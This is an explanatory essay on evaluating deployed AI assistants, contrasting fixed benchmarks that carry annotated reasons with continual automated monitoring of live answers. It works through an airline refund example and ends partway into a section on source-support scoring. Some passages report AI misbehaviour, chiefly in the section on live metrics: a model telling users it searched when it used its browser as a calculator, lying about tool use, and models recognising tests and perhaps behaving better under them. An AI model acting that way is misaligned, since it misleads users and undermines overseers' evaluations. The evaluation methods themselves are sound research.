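# Judging a deployed AI assistant: continual automated metrics versus fixed benchmarks with annotated reasons

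## What is being judged, and against what

An AI assistant is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that a company uses to answer people's questions and carry out their requests. Airlines, banks and shops use such assistants for bookings, disputes and refunds, and they need to know how often the answers are right. They can have software continually score the answers customers receive. They can also test the assistant on a fixed set of questions for which people have written down the right answers and the reasons for them. The two methods can give different results for the same assistant.

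The *deployed assistant* is the whole product that customers talk to. It includes the model, the operator's instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, a search function, tools that can change a booking, and the software that serves it all. Its *live answers* are what it tells real users, as opposed to its answers to test questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, likewise describes evaluating an agent (a model that can use tools and act) as evaluating the model and its surrounding software together.

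### A refund with the wrong reason

Suppose an airline has two refund rules. If the airline cancels a flight, every passenger gets a full refund. If a passenger cancels, only those with a flexible ticket get a refund, and only up to a day before departure. The airline cancels the flight of a customer with a basic ticket, who asks the assistant about a refund. The assistant replies that the customer is due a full refund because passengers may cancel for a refund up to a day before departure.

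The refund is right, but the assistant justifies it with the rule for flexible tickets, which does not apply to this customer's basic ticket. The customer gets the money and has no reason to complain. The next customer also holds a basic ticket, but their flight is running as planned. They rely on the same rule, cancel, and lose the fare.

Whether the assistant's answer passes a test depends on what the grader compares it with. A *reference answer* is one that people have fixed in advance as correct for a given question. OpenAI's developer guide gives a very simple example, in which a person has labelled the support ticket "My monitor won't turn on!" as a hardware problem, and the model passes if its output matches that label exactly. A *fixed benchmark* is a set of questions with stored reference answers that stays the same from one test to the next. If the reference answer to the refund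 question were "full refund due", the assistant's reply would pass.

Real airline benchmarks work much like this. In *τ-bench* (2024), a model plays the customer and the assistant under test handles the request. The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final booking database is identical to the single correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain all the necessary information. The refund answer would probably get 1 × 1 = 1, since the money has gone back and the customer knows it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reuses the airline tasks from a later version of this benchmark. Its description of the job includes never breaking airline policy, but the score on those tasks comes entirely from programmatic checks, not from a judge reading the explanation.

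An assistant can even pass with no reason at all. Some *τ-bench* tasks call for a refusal. The assistant should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and turn the customer down, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

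The benchmark needs an *annotated rationale* to catch the wrong rule. This is a human-written or human-marked record of why an answer is right or wrong. Here it might read: "Refund due because the airline cancelled. The flexible-ticket rule does not apply." *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, describes a similar error. It calls an answer "misgrounded" if it is correct but relies on a source that does not support it. Its example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). The study counts such answers, as well as false statements, as hallucinations, and argues that they may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

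Human-written records can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the original airline set's 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates the current version, which includes fixes contributed by users, to March 18, 2026.

### Grading without an answer key

A *reference-free metric* is an automated score that needs neither a reference answer nor an annotated rationale. Some apply simple rules, such as checking whether the reply cites a policy page. Others use an *automated judge*, a language model instructed to grade another model's answer. Anthropic's guide includes a worked refund task that uses both. Software checks that the refund went through, within a limit, and that the assistant verified the customer's identity. A judge assesses whether the assistant showed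 empathy, explained the outcome clearly and kept to the policy text it had looked up.

That last item checks *source support*, meaning whether the documents an assistant retrieved back up the claims in its answer. It might well miss the refund error. If the search step returned the page on flexible tickets, the claim would match the document, even though the document doesn't apply to this customer's ticket. *Hallucination-Free?* makes the same point about the word "grounded", which in computer science means sticking to the documents provided, relevant or not. A good judge could notice that this customer has a basic ticket, but experiments are needed to find out how often judges notice such things.

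Some tools call source support "faithfulness", which is confusing because researchers use that word for something else. *Faithfulness* is whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the model's answer. *Plausibility* is how well the stated reasons agree with the reasons people give. The refund answer has poor plausibility, since no agent who knew the rules would explain it that way. It could still be faithful, because the model may have applied the flexible-ticket rule and reached the right result by luck. The explanation would be unfaithful if the model based its answer on the cancellation notice and added the rule afterwards, but the customer would see the same text in both cases.

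### Where the questions come from

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, calls the distinction between offline and online evaluation fundamental. Offline evaluation uses static datasets prepared beforehand, while online evaluation includes monitoring the live system. The method of grading is a separate choice from the source of the questions. Either kind of evaluation can use human answer keys or automated scores, and all four combinations exist.

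*τ-bench* has fixed questions and a reference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on a chat model built mainly to be engaging, describes fixed questions without a reference. The developers give each new version the same prompts and score its answers with an automated judge or with rules. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), an early example of live questions without a reference, uses a judge model to look for false or unsupported claims.

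Judging answers to live questions against a reference is unusual, because nobody wrote a reference answer in advance. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a technical-support assistant whose monitoring system matches each live question to the most similar of 30 stored ones and uses that stored answer as the reference. The stored answer usually concerns a different customer. On test items that the researchers constructed, a judge making a literal comparison of the two texts marked all 50 correct answers as wrong, because the case numbers and other details differed. The false alarms stopped when the researchers told the judge to take only the procedure from the stored answer and to check facts against the live case. But the larger of their two judge models caught none of the 14 deliberately spoiled answers that had the wrong policy swapped in, which closely resemble the refund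 answer.

| | Graded with a reference | Graded without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | *τ-bench*: the final booking database must match a stored correct outcome | *CharacterFlywheel*: a judge or a rule scores answers to set prompts |
| **Live questions** | Chhabra and colleagues: a judge compares each answer with the nearest stored one | Friel and Sanyal: a judge looks for false or unsupported claims |

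Showing a judge the reference answer can change the score it gives the same output. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), automated judges graded the same outputs from three models twice, once with the correct tool call and once without it. The models ranked in broadly the same order both times, but all three scored higher when the judge had no reference.

A fixed benchmark can also be as automated as any live metric. Software can put the airline's test questions to the assistant every night and compare the results with the stored answers. Anthropic similarly recommends that once an assistant passes nearly all of a test set, the team keep running that set continuously to catch backsliding. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), on a customer-support agent, uses automated judges to measure the hallucination rate on its offline benchmark. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026)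 notes that the same checks of format and citations can run in the test suite and in the live product.

The fixed set adds a constant basis for comparison. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, applies one inspection procedure to recorded test conversations and to live traffic. The procedure evaluates every decision in a conversation, so a conversation with the right outcome can still count as a bad case. Developers can compare the rate of bad cases between versions of the agent on the frozen test because its denominator is fixed. The live rate lacks this constant basis because the mix of customers and requests keeps changing.

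### Why live answers come without annotated reasons

The airline cannot write annotated rationales for its live answers beforehand because, as Friel and Sanyal observe, users can type anything, and nobody can prepare a correct response for every possible input. Chhabra and colleagues add that a stored set can cover the kinds of question and the procedures for answering them, but never all the particular cases, assets and accounts.

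Annotating afterwards is possible but slow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite earlier research which found that correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or missing. Chhabra and colleagues set out a plan to check their own judge on 400 live conversations, with two domain experts labelling each one and a third settling disagreements. One check of one assistant would take at least 800 expert readings, and part of the work has to be repeated when the policies change.

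Participants in the institute's workshops worried about how to review system logs without invading users' privacy, and the report cites a warning that such logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Chhabra and colleagues would remove or scramble identifiers, paraphrase free text and drop any conversation in which personal data remains. These precautions are sensible, but the annotator then doesn't see exactly what the customer wrote, and a refund can depend on a detail such as the booking date.

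Even a patient expert with full access may find more than one correct reason. The refund might be due under both the airline's policy and consumer law, and an answer citing either would be fine. Test writers can avoid this difficulty, as *τ-bench* does, by defining the simulated customer so tightly that the policy allows only one outcome. With real customers, there is no guarantee of a single outcome, and the method sometimes fails even in a test. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task from the benchmark's second version, its model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the policy to find a better solution for the user, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

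### From dialogue metrics to automated judges

Researchers wanted to score conversations without an answer key long before today's assistants existed. Those working on dialogue systems first borrowed metrics from machine translation and text summarization that count the words a reply shares with a reference reply. These metrics agreed poorly with human judgments of individual replies, which is unsurprising because a good reply can use none of the expected words. In 2017 Ryan Lowe and colleagues trained a model to predict human ratings of replies. Its scores agreed better with human judgments, but it still took a reference reply as one of its inputs.

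Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, designed a metric that needs only the conversation itself, so that it could work on deployed systems. They had chatbots talk to themselves, paid crowd workers to rate the 5,000 resulting turns from 1 to 5, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agreed only weakly (a median correlation of 0.40), so it is unclear what standard the metric learned. When the researchers used the score as a reward for training a chatbot, empty and repetitive replies tended to score well. They said they could not tell which aspects of a reply the score captured.

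By 2023, a general-purpose language model could judge answers without special training. Friel and Sanyal gave one written instructions, had it judge each answer several times, and used the share of "yes" verdicts as the score. The model also wrote an explanation, which they considered useful to readers whether or not it reflected how the model reached its verdict. Chhabra and colleagues now describe automated judges as the default way to evaluate open-ended answers at scale.

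### The dispute

This has led to three positions. The first is that an operator should trust a fixed benchmark with annotated reasons above all, because only there do people know what the right answer is and why. The second is that automated metrics run continually on live answers matter most, because even a careful fixed set leaves out questions that customers will ask later. The third is that automated metrics should do most of the scoring, while people regularly review a sample to keep the metrics in line with human judgment. Anthropic's guide tends to favor the third. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions.

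The positions disagree about whether an automated judge can recognise a wrong answer without a reference, and whether it can recognise a misapplied rule when no person has marked the right one. They also disagree about which failures in deployed assistants each method has caught and which it has missed. The cause of a falling score is also open to dispute. The assistant may have got worse (*system drift*), the judge's scores may have moved away from the human standard it is meant to apply (*judge drift*), or customers may have started asking harder questions. An operator needs human labels to tell these causes apart, and the sides disagree about how many it needs and whether the airline would be willing to pay for them.

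## The case for fixed benchmarks with annotated reasons

Supporters of fixed benchmarks argue first that these benchmarks provide a constant basis for comparison. When an operator replaces the model behind its assistant and tests both versions on the same questions and reference answers, any difference in score beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from the assistant.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, made such a comparison with 289 hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They examined whether models derived their answers or took a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. Anthropic's Claude Opus took shortcuts in 50.3% of its solutions in version 4.5, 43.2% in version 4.6 and 20.4% in version 4.7. The rate rose to 35.2% in version 4.8, and accuracy fell. An operator that upgraded from 4.7 to 4.8 on the assumption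 that newer is better would have got a worse model, at least on this kind of problem. An automated judge classified the solutions, but the researchers had first calibrated their judges on solutions labelled by PhD-level experts.

Engineers also can't tell from a score alone what to fix when the airline's assistant gets 15% of refund questions wrong. In the refund example, the annotated rationale shows that the assistant applied the flexible-ticket rule, so an engineer would start by asking why the search step returned that page. *TrajAudit* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents by having annotators mark the earliest step that decided a run's failure and justify their choice in writing. Some reported errors aren't the assistant's fault and don't call for changing it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed the errors that six benchmarks had reported and attributed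 them to the model, the grader or the benchmark.

The argument most relevant to the refund customer is about the reasons themselves. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, point out that models can score well by exploiting accidental patterns in test data. They want benchmarks to require an explanation too, so that a model has to be right "for the right reasons". Their further claim that being able to explain an answer is enough to show understanding goes too far, because a model can write a textbook explanation for an answer it reached some other way. But the case needs only the weaker claim that getting both the answer and the reason right by luck is harder than getting just the answer right.

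Supporters of fixed benchmarks doubt that an automated judge can work unaided. In advice on testing AI-written code, Microsoft (2026) warns that the judge probably has the same knowledge gaps as the model it grades, so vague criteria let broken code pass with high scores. It recommends spelling out exactly what correct use looks like, which requires someone who knows what that is. Supporters also want tests that catch problems early. According to Anthropic's guide, teams without such tests get stuck in a loop, where they find faults only in the live product and each fix creates new ones.

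### Building the benchmark

Choosing questions for a fixed benchmark takes work. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) started with the 228 physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They removed those that needed an image, lacked an exact answer or tested only recall, which left 99. On close reading, they judged 16 of the 99 reference answers wrong or unphysical. They set aside nine questions to train and test their annotators, and later dropped 11 more that were ill-posed or had several defensible answers, leaving 79 for the main study.

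The annotators then need a shared definition of an error. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, but not an approach that the model tries, finds inadequate and drops. *TrajAudit* similarly counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. When Yeadon and colleagues piloted their scheme, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning. The three experts behind *TrajAudit* drafted criteria separately before merging them into one guideline, which is an easy way to expose such differences early.

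Several people should label each item independently. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a benchmark of reasoning over documents, which is close to what the airline's assistant does with its policy pages. Four annotators worked in two pairs, and both members of each pair labelled every step of the answers assigned to them. When they disagreed, a fifth person reviewed the conflicting labels, talked to both and decided.

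Researchers usually report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Pham and colleagues report a κ of 0.82 for whether a step is sound and 0.75 for the type of error it contains. Both are high for judgments about text.

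Somebody still has to settle the remaining conflicts. *LSR-Ben* (2026) uses three annotators per item, shows each of them the conflicting labels and the others' reasons, and keeps only labels with a majority. Yeadon and colleagues had one set of labels from physicists and another from a debate between two AI models. The lead author resolved conflicts between the two sets without seeing which label came from which. This guards against favoritism, but the hardest cases still depend on the judgment of one person, who set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer despite a reasoning error.

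### Scoring reasons by overlap

Annotators can record a reason by marking the words in a document that justify the answer. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets with such marks and proposed standard scores for comparing a model's marks with the human ones.

Suppose the airline's policy contains the sentence "If the airline cancels a flight, every passenger gets a full refund in cash." The annotators mark ten words, "airline cancels a flight, every passenger gets a full refund". The model marks eight, "every passenger gets a full refund in cash", six of which the annotators also marked.

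| Score | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the model's words that the annotators also marked | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of the annotators' words that the model also marked | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67 |
| Intersection-over-union | Shared words as a share of all words that either side marked | 6 ÷ (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.50 |

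DeYoung and colleagues count a model's passage as a match if its intersection-over-union with a human one is more than 0.5, so this passage, at exactly 0.5, does not match. It would match under the threshold in *BenchTrace* (2026), which applies the measure to ranges of steps in an agent's work and accepts 0.5.

The example also shows that the scores don't measure how much each word matters. The whole refund depends on the four words the model missed, "airline cancels a flight", but the F1 would still be 0.67 if it had missed four others. Schlegel and colleagues note more generally that overlap can be high when the meaning differs, and low when two people say the same thing in different words.

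What counts as a good score also depends on the task. When DeYoung and colleagues compared people's marks with one another, or with the majority's, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking. A model that scored 0.67 would be about as good as a person on the Wikipedia questions but well short of one on fact-checking. Recall depends on what annotators are told to mark. If the policy states the refund rule twice and the annotators marked only one place, a model that marks the other gets no credit. For part of the test data, DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark *all* the supporting evidence.

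Even so, overlap scores showed early on that a model can give good answers without giving good reasons. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results for a model that scored 92.0 out of 100 for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Its score for matching the passages people had marked was only 1.2, although its word-level F1 was 32.2, so it picked out some of the right words. These overlap scores measure the plausibility of a model's reasons, not their faithfulness.

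Today's assistants write their own explanations, so there may be no marked words to compare. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* instead scores how close GPT-5's explanations of 300 exam questions are in meaning to those in the source material, and reports an average of 0.707. That average is hard to act on, because an explanation that applied the flexible-ticket rule would share most of its subject matter with the correct one and might well score about as high.

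### Labelling reasoning step by step

Step labels deal with this problem more directly. The annotator divides the explanation into steps and judges each one. For the refund answer, the labels might look like this:

1. *The airline cancelled this customer's flight.* Correct.
2. *Passengers may cancel for a full refund up to a day before departure.* Wrong, because the policy limits this to flexible tickets.
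3. *The customer is therefore due a full refund.* The conclusion is correct, but it relies on step 2.

*GRACE* checks each step for source support, and a step passes if the documents support it or if it follows validly from them. A failed step gets an error category and a written explanation. Step 2 would fall under "Rule Violation", which covers ignoring a condition or an exception stated in the text.

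Step 3 is harder to classify. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) has a separate label, "Cascading Error", for a step like this, whose premise comes from an earlier faulty conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues avoid the difficulty by recording only the first false step. They decided against asking annotators which step did the most damage because they expected the answers to be less reliable.

Annotators often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In one pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on exactly where the first error was. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. The three evaluators for *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed about 91% of the time on average, so agreement depends a good deal on the material and on what the annotators have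 to decide. An operator can probably rely on such a benchmark to detect faulty explanations, but should be more careful about using it to locate the exact error.

The results so far favor having people do the labelling rather than software, despite the cost. *EngTrace* (2025) reports that its automated checks found only 36% of the flawed steps in correct answers to engineering problems. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models graded solutions that had a valid answer but invalid reasoning. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of them, and OpenAI's older o1 gave full marks to 74.8%.

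### Right answers with wrong reasons

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how often this happens. It tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and reason its way to one of the offered answers. Nine physicians graded these three parts in their own specialties, with the journal's answer and explanation to refer to.

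GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without reference material, a difference that could be due to chance. But 35.5% of the model's right answers, about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. Most of the flaws were in reading the image (27.2% of right answers), with fewer in the reasoning (12.4%) and the medical knowledge (8.9%). Some were fairly small. In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to attribute two skin lesions to the same disease.

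Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When others re-graded 34 of the cases, agreement (κ) was 0.70 for the reasoning but 0.47 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. With only nine physicians, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a benchmark needs annotators who could have answered its questions.

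Later models do better on medical images, but they still give some right answers with poor descriptions of the image. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in November 2025. Two radiologists rated how well each response described the images, separately from its overall quality. GPT-5.1 got 75 of the 94 questions from the 2025 exam right and 19 wrong, but 34 of its responses were rated poor for description. Even if all 19 wrong answers were among those 34, at least 15 right answers came with a poor description. By the same arithmetic, the minimum for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, is 2 out of 83 right answers.

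One question showed an ovarian cyst with a nodule on its wall that could be mistaken for cancer. All the models correctly chose a benign cyst, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule. They received the same mark as Gemini 3 Pro, which explained why the nodule was probably harmless. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 gave the correct cancer stage but reported an abdominal metastasis that did not exist.

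In text-based work, an answer can be soundly reasoned but cite the wrong source. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) compared 44 of GPT-5's correct answers to an orthopaedics exam with the official explanations. The reasoning fully matched in 42 of them, but seven of the 44 cited a source that did not exist or did not support the claim. An assistant that cites the wrong refund rule makes the same kind of error. A single reviewer checked all the answers in the study.

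The most useful evidence on how much these errors matter comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write out their solutions to the 79 physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. In eight of these, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that could not change the answer. Only two solutions, about 1% of those with a right answer, lacked a valid argument for it. In one, the model had to say whether a frequency would go up or down. It correctly said down, but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. This closely resembles the refund answer.

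Other studies give much higher rates, but they measure different things. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of the answers with at least one bad step still ended correctly, but Pham and colleagues had chosen answers on which automated judges disagreed, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Ren and colleagues report that shortcuts lay behind 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, a weak model included for comparison. They regard these rates as lower bounds because their panel of judge models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. Misses did outnumber false alarms in their check, where about a third of the solutions contained a shortcut. With the same error rates, however, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut, so the figures for the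 better models could be too high.

A shortcut isn't always a wrong reason, either. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and it finds them by trying numbers of about the right size. They count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number can be factored into primes in only one way, so once the product matches, the answer is proved. A teacher might reasonably object to the method, but a customer who needed the primes would not. A benchmark that only counts flawed explanations will therefore mix many slips that are harmless to an operator with a few cases like the refund. The annotators should also record whether the answer depends on the error.

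### When annotators disagree

Critics object that there may be no single right reason to annotate. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. *LiTEx* (2025) documents cases where annotators choose the same label but explain it differently, sometimes after highlighting the same words. Similar reasons can also lead to different labels. In an example from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), two judgments both depended on whether a scene could be placed in Colorado, but one was "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

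One reply is that benchmark builders can tell careless mistakes from legitimate differences. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset in which four annotators labelled about 500 items and wrote an explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. If the others accept an unusual explanation, the benchmark can include it as a valid reason. If the annotator who wrote it later rejects it, it was probably a mistake.

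Another reply is that disagreement is a reason to collect explanations, since labels alone would hide it. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who reason in the same way are likely to choose the same label, more so than annotators who choose the same label are to reason in the same way. If two of the airline's experts disagree about a refund because they read the policy differently, the airline learns that its policy is unclear. Both replies are convincing, but the second round adds to the cost of an already expensive method.

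### One stored answer and many good ones

A benchmark with a single reference answer can mark down an answer that is equally good or better, which is a particular worry for assistants that adapt to the user. Movidi and Russell (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, tested AiVisor, a prototype that answers university students' questions about their studies and can use their academic records. They compared ten configurations with and without personalisation on 12 questions, each with one answer that a faculty advisor had verified.

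The personalised answers scored slightly lower on BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of the reference (0.841 against 0.848), but higher on source support (0.711 against 0.655). Movidi and Russell conclude that BERTScore penalised the assistant for personalising its answers, which was its job, because a good answer for one student should differ from a generic one.

This is plausible, but their results don't establish it. Three other scores also compared the answers with the reference, and personalised answers did better on all three. In a statistical model that separated the effects of the settings, personalisation by itself lowered the combined score for reasoning and source support. Combining it with an instruction that gave the assistant a role produced small gains, but only in some cases. No person rated the answers, so nobody knows whether the departures from the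 reference were improvements.

Yeadon and colleagues give a clearer example of the problem. One of the physics questions they dropped required a standard value for the maximum number of load cycles in a fatigue test. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that chose it would have been marked wrong regardless of its reasoning.

The remedy is to store several answers, or to store what any good answer must contain. DeYoung and colleagues accept a match with any of the human rationales. Ren and colleagues define a valid solution as one that uses any method experts would accept, whether or not it resembles the reference. For the refund, the benchmark could require the answer to rely on the airline's cancellation, and accept either the airline's policy or consumer law as the basis. If the question includes the customer's details, annotators can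 also write an answer tailored to that customer. These methods don't help with a good answer that no expert anticipated, so someone still has to read the failures before trusting the score.

### Questions nobody thought of

The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed benchmark covers only what its writers had in mind. Schlegel and colleagues, who support annotated reasons, concede this for misinformation on social media, where events keep producing claims about new topics. An airline has the same problem whenever it changes its fares or a new kind of disruption occurs. Public questions can also leak into later models' training data.

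Supporters answer that benchmark writers can draw both error categories and new questions from real failures instead of imagining them. To build their error categories, Pham and colleagues had a model criticise reasoning steps in its own words, grouped the more than 30,000 criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight categories. For new questions, Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of an Anthropic engineer's advice, describes how a team fixes a failure that a customer has reported and then adds the case to its test set, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. Schlegel and colleagues suggest going further and having people search for questions that the current model gets wrong and most humans get right.

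These additions make the set less fixed. To compare versions fairly, the airline would have to report the old questions separately or run the old version of the assistant on the new questions. Customer reports are also a poor source for the failures that annotated reasons are most useful for catching, since a customer who gets the right refund for the wrong reason has nothing to report.

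## The case for automated metrics that run continually on live answers

Software that checks answers as they go out can reveal a problem within hours, so an operator doesn't have to wait for complaints. Live metrics measure the product customers are using today, including the pages its search function now returns. They also cover customers' real questions without anyone having to write them in advance, and can be applied to far more conversations than people could read.

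The best recent evidence that real questions matter is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the old model's reply and had a newer model write its own. It then estimated the rates of unwanted behaviors, such as lying about tool use, and compared them with the rates after release. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, an error that would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 messages into about 15 or 7. Where a rate changed substantially with the new model, these forecasts were better than those from the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses for launch decisions. Reading all the conversations at two minutes each would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work.

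The replays would also have exposed a new kind of fault before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search, and it's hard to imagine anyone writing a test question for that beforehand. Models can also often recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of items from traditional test sets. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, those sets overstate how well it behaves.

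OpenAI replayed old conversations before a release, so the study supports using real questions more directly than continual monitoring. But the researchers checked their forecasts against live use, which makes the live measurement the standard. However, they measured the forecast and live rates in the same way, so a behavior that their graders can't recognize would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

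Detecting problems quickly matters most when the airline's engineers haven't released any changes themselves. Another department may still rewrite the refund page, or the model's supplier may update the model. A nightly run of fixed questions would catch such a change only if one of the questions happened to cover what changed.

### How a monitoring pipeline works

Dropbox, a file-storage company, runs an assistant called Dash that searches a customer's files and messages and answers questions about them. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) describe how the company monitors Dash in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*. They work for Dropbox, and the accounts discussed later from GitHub, a software-hosting company, are also by engineers writing about their employer's product. Such accounts are probably more reliable about what went wrong than about how well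 things turned out.

The pipeline starts with a log, in which Dropbox records each sampled response with its context and a trace of what the search step found. For the refund answer, the log should hold the customer's question, the policy pages, the booking data, the reply, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The pages are needed to check later whether the sources support the reply, and the versions are needed to tell which change came just before a drop in scores.

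Simple rules cost almost nothing and can run on every answer, but a judge model costs money each time, so operators usually score a sample. Suppose the airline has 20,000 conversations a day and scores a random 5% of them, or 1,000. A fault that affects one conversation in 200 will turn up in the sample about five times a day, and one that affects one in 20,000 will turn up about once every 20 days. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The airline might also pick out risky conversations to score, such as those in which the assistant changed a booking, but it should leave these out of the average because they don't represent ordinary traffic.

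Kulkarni and colleagues run the scoring alongside the customer's request, so nobody waits for it. But the customer may act on the answer before the score arrives, so this kind of monitoring mostly protects later customers.

Scores then need grouping by topic. If refund questions make up 5% of the airline's traffic and the pass rate on them falls from 95% to 75%, the overall pass rate falls by only one percentage point (0.05 × 20), which looks like normal daily variation on a chart of all conversations.

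Dropbox's dashboards track medians over periods such as one, six and 24 hours, and an alert goes out when a metric passes a set threshold. A median can hide failures when most scores are perfect. If 60% of answers score 1.0 and 40% score 0, the median is still 1.0. Operators should also watch the share of failures, and Dropbox's dashboards include pass and fail rates. An alert doesn't show whether the assistant or the judge has changed, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out.

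Somebody has to connect the alert to the right score, and this can go wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The built-in judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 software-generated test conversations, but the automated gate meant to stop faulty versions failed none of them. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few hard rules, and never used the judge's scores.

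People review examples at the end of the pipeline. Kulkarni and colleagues found failures among low-scoring live answers that their artificial test questions had often missed, including trouble with rare file formats and prompts the system had cut off for length. Some became labelled items in the fixed test set. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends human review when the judge's confidence is low, its verdict conflicts with an existing label, or a mistake would have serious consequences. It also recommends checking some high-confidence cases, because a judge can repeat the same mistake with high confidence every time.

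### Rule checks

Software can check that a reply contains a link, that the link opens, or that the refund amount equals the fare in the booking record. A change to Dash can't go forward if its answers fail a check for citations. Zhang and colleagues note that a simple text pattern could catch some of the ordering assistant's cruder faults, such as an invented "~17% of orders" or a reply in Vietnamese during an English conversation. A rule covers only what it tests, so a link that opens may still lead to the wrong policy.

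Dropbox came to value such checks after older metrics missed flaws in answers. Its engineers had used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer, and BERTScore, which compares meanings. Some answers scored high on ROUGE without citing a source, and some scored high on BERTScore despite containing made-up file names. The engineers then used automated judges for much of the evaluation, because these could read the retrieved documents along with the answer.

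### Source support

To score source support, software splits an answer into separate claims, compares each with the retrieved text, and calculates:

source support = claims that the retrieved text backs ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose the airline has cancelled a customer's flight and the assistant replies: "You are due a full refund. It includes your seat fee. The money will go back to your card. It will arrive within three days." The retrieved page supports the first three claims but gives 14 days for the payment. The score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

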